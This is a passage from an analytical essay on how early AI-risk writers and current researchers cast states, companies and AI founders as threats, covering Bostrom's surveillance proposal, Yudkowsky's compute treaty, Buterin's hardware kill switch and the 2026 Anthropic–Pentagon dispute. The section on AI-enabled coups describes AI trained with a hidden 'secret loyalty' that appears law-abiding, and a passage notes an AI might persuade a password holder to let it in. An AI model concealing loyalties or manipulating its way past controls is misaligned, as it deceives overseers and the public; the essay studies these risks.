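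He does not think governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building the system, because it would take many years to build and a blogger might at any time publish a way to turn a recent biology paper into a weapon. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. But he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on.

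Bostrom also warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellions, and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives. A world government might adopt a bad ideology and never let anyone try an alternative. To reduce these risks, he suggests that the system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that officials should see only what they need. Cryptography could help enforce those limits, so the cypherpunks' tools would protect people from abuse by the watchers but would no longer let them avoid being watched.

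Bostrom says repeatedly that he is giving one reason in favour of surveillance and has not weighed it against everything else. According to Futurism, he told the TED conference in 2019 that there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" to both mass surveillance and global governance. Some readers still thought he was recommending them.

### Replies to Bostrom

Hanson replied to a draft of the paper in 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he called himself a big fan of Bostrom, but noted that Bostrom had for years pointed out "future problems where more governance could help". This description is fair, and it suggests a weakness in Bostrom's method. Somebody who studies only the disasters that a stronger government could prevent will keep finding reasons for a stronger government. Bostrom admits that he wrote almost nothing in the paper about the disasters such a government might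 cause, because he considers them well known.

Maxwell Tabarrok argued at greater length against enlarging the state in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Bostrom had discussed the dangers of totalitarianism and had never claimed his plan would solve everything. Tabarrok conceded that some of his language had been "a little sloppy", but said he had also noted that Bostrom was giving a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh.

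The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) called Bostrom's paper important, and began his notes on it with a passage by Carl Sagan about why we see no sign of alien civilisations. BillK (2019) had the same thought on the Extropians' successor list. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* quoted a news article about the paper and asked whether this was another reason for the "Great Silence". The silence is weak evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis, because intelligent life may be rare.

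Dan TheBookMan (2019) answered that the scheme sounded like a "recipe for turn-key despotism". He had not read the paper and did not know that Bostrom used nearly the same phrase. He asked what would have happened to "sexually unconventional people" if governments had had this technology around 1950. Hal Finney had raised the same worry in 1998. This worry is still one of the best objections to total surveillance, because many social reforms began with people who were quietly breaking the law.

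Dan preferred to settle people around the solar system, so that no single disaster could reach all of them. This might save the species, but it would not help the billions of people still on Earth.

Bostrom's own definitions give the best reason to doubt his trade. He counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, but people could recover from that. A permanent world dictatorship would ruin humanity's future, which he classes as an existential catastrophe and therefore as worse. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable in this way, and surveillance would halve the danger. It would then have a 5 per cent chance of preventing devastation. If it also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 2 percentage points, and such a dictatorship were three times as bad as the devastation, surveillance would do more harm than good. These figures are invented,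 but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on such figures, and Bostrom gives none for the risk of dictatorship.

### Yudkowsky's treaty

Yudkowsky had argued in his Principle of Nonsuppression that people should not stop a technology by force. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down every large AI training run. He wanted them to limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. They would track every graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most AI, and make no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium.

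This is closer to what Eugene Leitl proposed in 2000 than to Yudkowsky's reply at the time, although states acting under a published treaty, rather than one frightened man, would make the decision.

Yudkowsky changed his mind more about engineers than about governments. In 2000 he still wanted to leave the first superhuman AI to its engineers. In January 2026 he debated More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another well-known Extropian, online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that he now considers Friendly AI a failed project. He argued that today's language models are "black boxes" whose inner workings nobody can properly inspect, so a superintelligence built with the same methods would kill everyone. This argument removes most of the reason for leaving the decision to engineers.

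He set out the treaty more fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The halt would work roughly like this:

1. Governments find the chips. This is easier than finding most weapons, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips.
2. Anyone who owns more than a few must keep them in places that the treaty's inspectors can monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, so it would be illegal to keep nine in a garage.
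3. Inspectors from several countries make sure that nobody uses the monitored chips to train more powerful AI.
4. The law forbids people to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI methods.
5. If a country refuses to comply, the others try diplomacy, then sabotage or an attack on the data centre.

At first this would affect few people directly, because a server with eight such chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and hardly anyone keeps one at home. But the server uses only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. A satellite can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not a single hidden server. Enforcing the low limit would require records of who bought every chip, and inspectors who could enter private buildings.

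Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that licensing and monitoring AI development would probably fail and would concentrate power among those who kept access. Others worry that governments would gain tight control over computing at a time when many democracies are weakening, and that AI could help an authoritarian ruler use that control to stay in power permanently.

They have a good case that the monitoring would spread. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, one chip could do work that had required eight chips two years earlier, and a good gaming computer might be able to do it less than two years after that. The limit on computing power would have to keep falling, as Yudkowsky said in *Time*, until inspectors had to monitor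 equipment that millions of people own. AI would then resemble Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons, and governments would have a reason to monitor everyone under a treaty that began with data centres.

The ban on publishing research is meant to prevent this by slowing the rate at which methods improve. But it replaces some of the surveillance of chips with surveillance of research. Yudkowsky once imagined anonymous programmers sending encrypted code to an underground AI project, and enforcing his treaty would now require catching such people.

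Yudkowsky answers that his treaty would restrain governments as well as companies, and that inspectors from rival countries would have reasons to report one another. That is better protection than a national licensing agency could offer, though great powers often ignore inspections when it suits them. In a follow-up to the *Time* article, he wrote that all politics rests on force, and cited the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, a favourite of libertarians, on the duty to admit it. He argued that anyone who supports a law accepts that police may have to enforce it, and that the same is true of a treaty. Libertarians have long made the same point about taxes, usually to argue for fewer of them.

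The treaty would also keep any company or government from controlling a superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that whoever could control one would be "enormously powerful". But he treated this power as a separate issue from the risk of extinction, which he spends most of his time on.

His colleagues' case for the treaty depends mainly on how likely extinction is. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, even a fairly oppressive system of inspection would be justified, but somebody who puts the risk at 2 per cent has much more reason to worry about what the inspectors would do next. At the January debate, Yudkowsky wanted the United States and China to be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the treaty. Mindplex reported that he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if the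 policy started a conventional war.

The debate also returned to an old joke of Yudkowsky's, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke summarizes Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability. If the joke were literally true, the IQ needed would fall from 160 to 145 in about 22 years, and the number of people clever enough would rise from about 250,000 to almost 11 million.

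Others at the debate proposed a "technological immune system" in place of total control, including vaccines for engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" for dangers from AI. They also wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, whereas Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence has to be safe the first time. Vaccines are a sensible example because they also help against natural diseases and don't require surveillance. It is much harder to see what a lawyer bot could do about a superintelligence that ignored the law.

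### Wei Dai

Dai once hoped to make government permanently unnecessary by making violence impossible, and now thinks that solving some of the problems AI creates may require pausing its development for several decades. Besides an AI seizing control, these problems include AI systems that may be able to suffer, machines that can manipulate people, and concentrated power. Only governments could hold back companies and rival countries for that long, so Dai's position requires much of the government power that crypto-anarchy was supposed to abolish.

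On LessWrong, Dai has listed as one of Yudkowsky's harmful influences on the field the plan to race to build a Friendly AI before anybody builds an unfriendly one. Dai says he argued against it from the beginning and acknowledges that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to undo it.

Dai's worry about concentrated power is mostly about economics. In his 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he argued that companies stop growing partly because large groups of people are hard to coordinate. Workers misunderstand each other, hide bad news and pursue their own careers. Copies of an AI that all served the same chief executive would have far fewer of these problems.

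In a simple model, each worker brings in *b* dollars, and coordinating *n* workers costs *c* × *n*² dollars. Profit is *bn* − *cn*², which is highest when *n* = *b*/(2*c*). If AI cuts *c* to a thousandth of its present value, the most profitable size for a company becomes a thousand times larger. Dai thought that having one company run the entire economy might even be the most efficient way to produce goods, and that competition could push countries towards it.

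One of the Extropians' main reasons for trusting markets was that no planner can gather as much information as prices contain. If AI removes that limit, a central planner could outperform the market, and spontaneous order would offer no protection against a giant company or a state that owned one. Dai has since written that the nature of advanced AI may favour concentrated power and "defy any good solutions".

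As in his 1997 objection to David Brin's transparent society, Dai asks what powerful people would have an incentive to do, without assuming they will be officials. Of the people on both lists, he kept the fear of concentrated power most fully, but he dropped the idea that individuals could use cryptography to escape it.

Dai has not dropped cryptography itself. His home page lists his involvement in Bitvise, a company that makes software for secure remote connections. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, published an interview in which he discussed his career, the danger of AI "superpersuasion", and whether well-designed institutions would be enough for a good future. The audio is an AI voice reading a transcript, to protect his privacy.

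### Those who kept the older fear

More still opposes the kind of control Yudkowsky wants, but his argument in January was mostly about the harm of delay. A Mindplex reviewer who openly takes the pro-AI side reported him as saying that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. Ageing kills roughly 100,000 people a day, so a ten-year delay to a cure would mean about 365 million deaths, or a little over 4 per cent of everyone now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. More's argument therefore works only if the risk is small or a delay would not reduce it much. It also depends on AI curing ageing promptly.

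Max More's distrust of central control has a longer history. In 2004 he proposed the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid a new technology until they know it is safe. More wanted to protect the freedom to innovate and to count the harm done by restrictions as well as by inventions. His principle allows some regulation but puts much of the burden of proof on those who want it.

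In 2024 Metzger, whose distrust of governments went back to his Cypherpunks days, helped start the Alliance for the Future, a Washington group that campaigned against restrictions on AI. May had advised cypherpunks to write software instead of lobbying, but software alone could do little to stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

Hanson has given the most detailed reasons for his distrust. He has warned that a world government might slowly decay, as old software and old companies do, with no rival left to replace it. He also doubts that one AI will suddenly outgrow everybody else's, so he sees less need for an emergency power. In 2023 he suggested that courts award much larger damages when the harm an AI did resembled the early stages of a runaway AI. Developers would have to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. This would need far less surveillance than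 Yudkowsky's treaty, but it depends on small accidents coming before a large one, because nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

Disagreement about the size of the danger explains only part of the difference in views. The Foresight Institute published "Similar premises, opposite conclusions", a four-hour conversation between Yudkowsky and Mark Miller, a computer scientist who had worked with Eric Drexler on markets for software. Miller takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, but has long preferred many competing systems that cannot break into one another, rather than a single authority over all of them. One subject they discussed was seL4, the core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

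Miller's approach is the closest of these to John Gilmore's wish for guarantees from mathematics instead of laws. It could make computers much harder for an AI to take over, and AI is now making proofs about software far easier to write. But such proofs don't cover faults in the chip that runs the software, and an AI might still persuade the person who has the password to let it in.

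## Who is cast as the danger in today's work on AI and power?

Much of the recent work on AI and power treats the head of an AI company as a possible dictator, alongside presidents and generals. Some of it covers the danger of a company and a government acting together. Some libertarians still hold the older view that the threat comes from the state, and the investor Peter Thiel warns that a world government formed to control AI could be worse than AI itself.

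### The OpenAI founders' e-mails

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, they feared a rival company, Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that on 25 May that year Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. By 2016 Musk feared a dictatorship through Google's DeepMind laboratory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

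In 2017 the founders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computers and began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would leave him with a quarter of the influence.

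Two of Musk's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, did not believe he would give up control. On 20 September 2017 they sent an e-mail titled "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI (2024) later published in full. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

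Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Musk was making the same exit argument that Yudkowsky had once applied to his own engineers. Sutskever and Brockman had the stronger argument, since people who leave an AI company cannot take its data centres with them.

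Later events complicated their point. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within days. The employees' threat worked because Microsoft had computers for them to use, and the threat protected Altman from the board that was supposed to control him.

Musk answered the "Honest Thoughts" e-mail nine minutes after it arrived, writing that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. In the same e-mail, Sutskever and Brockman had also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

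Governments had a smaller part in these messages. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied the same day with a three-stage path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and finally to a "Government project (when: ??)". He expected a state to end up with the technology, but when he and Sutskever wrote about dictatorship two months later, they named two heads of private laboratories as the possible dictators.

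The e-mails became public because Musk sued OpenAI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covered the messages released through the lawsuit, and OpenAI posted its own selection on 13 December 2024 to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. OpenAI chose what to include and blacked out some passages, so its post is a poor guide to who behaved well, but it is much better evidence of what the founders feared, because they wrote the messages privately, years before the lawsuit. They were also bargaining over who would control the company, though, and talk of dictatorship helped their side.

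### AI-enabled coups

Seven and a half years later, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, set out in detail how a few people could use AI to seize power. They wrote it for Forethought, the research organisation that later interviewed Wei Dai. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

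Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to fire, civil servants have to carry out orders, and either may refuse. Davidson and his co-authors apply Eric Drexler's old worry about states with machine workers to chief executives as well, and describe three routes to power:

| Route | How it could work | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI systems and robots that obey one person replace the officials and soldiers who might have refused | Mostly heads of state and military officials |
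| Secret loyalty | Somebody trains an AI to appear law-abiding while it works for a hidden master | Mostly leaders of AI projects |
| Exclusive access | A few people keep for themselves an AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons | Senior people in an AI project or a government |

Secret loyalty is the route to a coup that a company could take without a government noticing. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems. The executive orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which helps build the one after it. The army tests a later model, finds that it follows orders and puts it in charge of drones. The loyalty becomes apparent only on the day of the coup, and by then no employee needs to be part of the plot.

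The report makes separate recommendations for companies and governments. AI projects should write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups of people. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

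Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk if plotters would need all the systems, but increases it if one compromised system in the wrong place would be enough. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of selling a secretly loyal system, the chance that all three do so is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. With a single supplier, the chance is 10 per cent.

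These remedies also rely on companies and governments to restrain each other, which fails if a president and a chief executive plan the coup together. Clipper had the same weakness, because its two escrow agencies could collude. Some of those who share access and check the audits would therefore have to be independent of both leaders, such as courts, opposition parties or foreign allies.

The report assumes that AI will obey whoever tries to seize power with it. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post on LessWrong pointed out that such a person would have to trust the AI with enormous power, and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. A human coup would therefore make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. If this is right, people who fear dictators have good reason to support the same audits as people who fear runaway machines.

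### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic publicly disputed who may set limits on military AI. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. In autumn 2025 it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

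The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company's representatives that the department had plenty of other suppliers, and that none of them would ever hold "veto power" over it.

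He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might treat the company as a danger to national security and declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation came in early March, under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

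| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The department |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no good evidence that it would sabotage its models | The secretary could reasonably treat a supplier's restrictions as a risk to military operations |

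The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

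No settlement has emerged. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

A good deal of this fits the old picture of a private developer resisting the state. The dispute was partly about mass surveillance. Judge Lin agreed that the government was free to take its business elsewhere, but the government went much further. It had won AT&T over with a large order in the 1990s, but in 2026 it tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers after the company refused its demands. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. In its rehearing request, it argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported.

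But Anthropic was also a military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and its red line on surveillance covered only Americans. Biddle (2026) sued to obtain the contract records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Amodei discussed the new Mythos model with White House officials, and the NSA reportedly began using it.

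The protection Anthropic offered was also weak, because its limits existed only in a contract. The company could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had it. That badly weakens the government's claim about sabotage, but it also means that Americans had only the department's promise to keep to the terms. A supplier's terms protect people even less than the laws that John Gilmore distrusted, because the customer can change suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

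The department's supporters had a serious argument about who should decide. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, the department might have needed approval from a few executives in the middle of a battle. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch, but it does not justify barring an aircraft-parts maker from using Claude for its accounts.

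Another argument for labeling Claude a supply risk would also apply to its rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Nobody can fully explain how OpenAI's or Google's models work either, and the government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

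### Who controls Anthropic

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize power over military decisions and wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Anthropic's executives are indeed unelected. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and *Fortune* described a structure that would give public shareholders almost no control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her equity, but they would keep the vote after doing so. Their control ends only once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date,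 though it can change.

This arrangement is safer than the company Musk proposed in 2017, because seven founders and a board of trustees can disagree with one another. It should also make the next government demand easier to refuse, even if shareholders would rather take the money. But the public has no vote, and three founders would be enough to keep the arrangement going. Bill Hibbard asked who would choose an AI's values, and here it would be more or less this small group of founders and trustees.

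Voting rules are also a poor guide to what the people in charge could do with the models. The founders might hold every vote and still use Claude only as they say they do, or lose a vote while a secretly loyal system already works for them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore ask for audits and shared access, so that outsiders can check what a company does with its AI whether or not its founders are honest. Anthropic's refusal in February protected people from one use of its technology by the state, but not from Anthropic itself.

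### The state as the threat

A libertarian could reply that the dispute shows that the state has the real power. Trump and Hegseth did enormous damage to one of the world's leading AI companies with two social media posts, and it took six months to get a judgment against them. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, argues more generally that scientists who warn about "bad actors" using AI never mention the state, which has the worst record. It also objects that they say "we" must control the technology, as if the state and society were the same thing. The article grants that "crony corporate power" can win favours from governments, but maintains that the state is clearly in control.

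As evidence, the article notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation paid for early work on neural networks, and that AI companies now sell to intelligence and defence agencies. It also expresses hope that AI will help ordinary people check up on governments, for example by summarising laws and analysing public spending. It adds that much could depend on whether future AI is open, decentralised and encrypted. This is close to what the cypherpunks wanted for money and e-mail.

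AI experts do mention the state, contrary to the claim that they never do. Forethought's short list of likely plotters includes heads of state, and Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay. The point about funding is weak too, because who paid for a technology forty years ago is poor evidence of who controls it now. DARPA also paid for the beginnings of the internet, and the cypherpunks used that network to get away from the government.

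The deeper problem is that the article follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Companies look harmless by comparison because they have no armies, but a company with secretly loyal drones would have an army. After a successful coup, the chief executive would be the state, and a libertarian could then claim to have been right to fear the state all along. However, a warning that applies to companies only after they have taken over would come too late to be useful.

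Thiel's version is more original. He co-founded PayPal, which he once hoped would give people a currency beyond the reach of governments, and he was an important early donor to the Singularity Institute. In 2018, with China's surveillance in mind, he said that cryptocurrency is libertarian and AI is communist, because AI helps whoever is at the centre.

In June 2025 Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that people who worry about existential risks should count a totalitarian world state among them. He argued that the usual answer to every such risk is world government. For AI, that would mean an authority that controls all computers and logs every keystroke, and he wondered whether this would be worse than the original danger. He describes the choice in Christian terms, as one between Armageddon and the Antichrist, and expects the Antichrist to gain power by constantly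 talking about Armageddon.

Thiel's argument is a sensible reply to Nick Bostrom's freedom tag, since fear of a catastrophe could lead people to accept a permanent tyranny. It is less convincing as an argument against every international agreement. Inspectors have enforced the ban on chemical weapons since 1997 without anything like a world government. Thiel would have to show that rules for AI chips must grow into rules for everything. His strongest evidence would be that AI needs less and less computing power, which is also a problem for Yudkowsky's treaty.

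Thiel also says much less about the companies that would equip his tyrant. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. When Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building, Thiel answered that he did not think that was what he was doing. The Mises article calls him a "fake libertarian" because Palantir helps the government watch people.

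### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts both sides. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions, and cryptographic proofs that let people share medical data without revealing who they are. He wants tools that keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

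Buterin cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme case of central control and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives the example of Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research. He also expects that if a superintelligence destroys humanity, a military will probably be responsible. Any safety law would by default exempt the government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. He fears states and companies together, which is easy to understand given the Pentagon's contracts.

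He is nearly as critical of people who want to decentralise AI and do nothing more. He argues that if attack remains easier than defence, either there will be a catastrophe or somebody will offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. The Mises article's hope for open and encrypted AI does not resolve this problem.

His preferred form of regulation is legal liability. Users would pay for the harm they do with AI, and so would the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would even consider making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it in a disaster, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security. But he admits that lawsuits cannot reach militaries.

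If he became convinced that this was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He suggests putting a small control chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. Each signature would cover every machine in the world, so nobody could shut down a rival's data centre and keep their own running. Hibbard's chips of 2003 had no such protection. The signatures would also need cryptography that survives the weaknesses AI companies found in 2026.

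Requiring all three signatures makes the AI hardware easy to stop. If each body has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency and refusing to sign, the hardware stops 87.5 per cent of the time. If any two signatures were enough, it would stop only half the time. Requiring all three also causes more false alarms. If each body has a 1 per cent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of a needless worldwide halt is about 3 per cent a year, compared with 0.03 per cent if two signatures were enough. A government that controlled one of the three bodies could also threaten to stop everybody's AI unless it got its way.

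The plan is still much less intrusive than cameras around people's necks, and Buterin leaves consumer laptops out of it. But his own point about militaries applies to it too. The governments that would have to require these chips are the ones most likely to exempt their armies, and a company with a large military contract could ask for the same exemption.

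## Did the lists' politics cause the neglect of private developers?

The lists' politics probably caused the neglect only in part. Libertarianism helps explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky opposed regulation so firmly around 2000. It explains less well why he took so little interest in who would own a superintelligence, because his lack of interest hardly changed after he came to support air strikes by governments.

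The charge against the early AI risk writers makes three claims:

- They assumed that the state was the villain.
- They ignored private developers.
- Libertarian politics caused both.

The third claim is the hardest to establish. It implies that people with the same expectations about technology but different politics would have examined companies more closely. This can't be tested directly, so the best available test is to compare people who agreed about technology or politics, but not both.

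### What the critics argue

David Golumbia, an English professor, came closest to making this charge in his posthumous book *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), although he was writing about digital technology in general. He argued that right-wing ideology shaped the digital world from the start, according to the publisher's summary in Progressive Geographies' *David Golumbia, Cyberlibertarianism* (2025). He used "cyberlibertarianism" to mean the view that democratic governments cannot or should not oversee digital technology.

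Publishers Weekly's review of David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism* found him most persuasive on groups that use talk of digital rights to block regulation for the benefit of business. His example was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he accused of denouncing regulation as government surveillance while keeping quiet about private companies. The charge against the lists is very similar, but Golumbia overstated his case against the foundation, which complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2015 about Google's collection of schoolchildren's data.

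The same reviewer called the book hit-or-miss, and Logos' *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism* criticised its confused structure, while noting that Golumbia was seriously ill when he finished it. One of Golumbia's observations does fit the lists well. *The Uses of Disorder* (Galloway, 2024) explains that cyberlibertarians often compare the internet to Gutenberg's printing press and expect it to sweep away the old gatekeepers. Tim May made this comparison in his manifesto. Yudkowsky also used Gutenberg as an example, writing in *The Singularitarian Principles* that if opponents of technology had their way, Gutenberg "would have been burned at the stake". But May expected cryptography to transform corporations as well as governments, so the comparison did not require anyone to ignore companies.

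Sobel and Grimmelmann argue in *No Mods, No Masters* that cyberlibertarians, including the cypherpunks, dreamed of escaping "all forms of human control", and that their successors increasingly want to escape the organisations that moderate online content. Many of those organisations are private companies. If Sobel and Grimmelmann are right, somebody who took cypherpunk ideas seriously would have had good reason to fear a company that controlled everyone's AI.

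The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize a broader group of seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence, and that this motive is rooted in eugenics. According to a digest by Globaia, they also cite 1996 messages from the Extropians list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Those messages are evidence about the members' views on race, but we can infer little from them about whether the members feared states more than companies.

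Torres came closer to the political claim in a Tribune interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), calling Extropianism "very libertarian" and noting that Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* was on its reading list. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that the seven ideologies explain both the billions of dollars going into AI and the calls to pause it. Because this explanation covers both, it can't predict who will worry about AI companies.

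Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* makes a similar objection. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that AI will largely determine the future. But Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share those assumptions, and Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research while Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. I would not expect the peasant's description of American politics to explain a vote on antitrust law, and the TESCREAL label is similarly poor at explaining views about companies.

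*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), examines how the AI safety community sustains itself, covering its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. The paper dates the community from the early 2000s, so it bears only indirectly on the lists. But it opens with an imaginary student who reads about AI risk, joins a technology company to reduce it, and builds language models there. Someone in that position has a reason to think well of AI companies, regardless of their views on the state.

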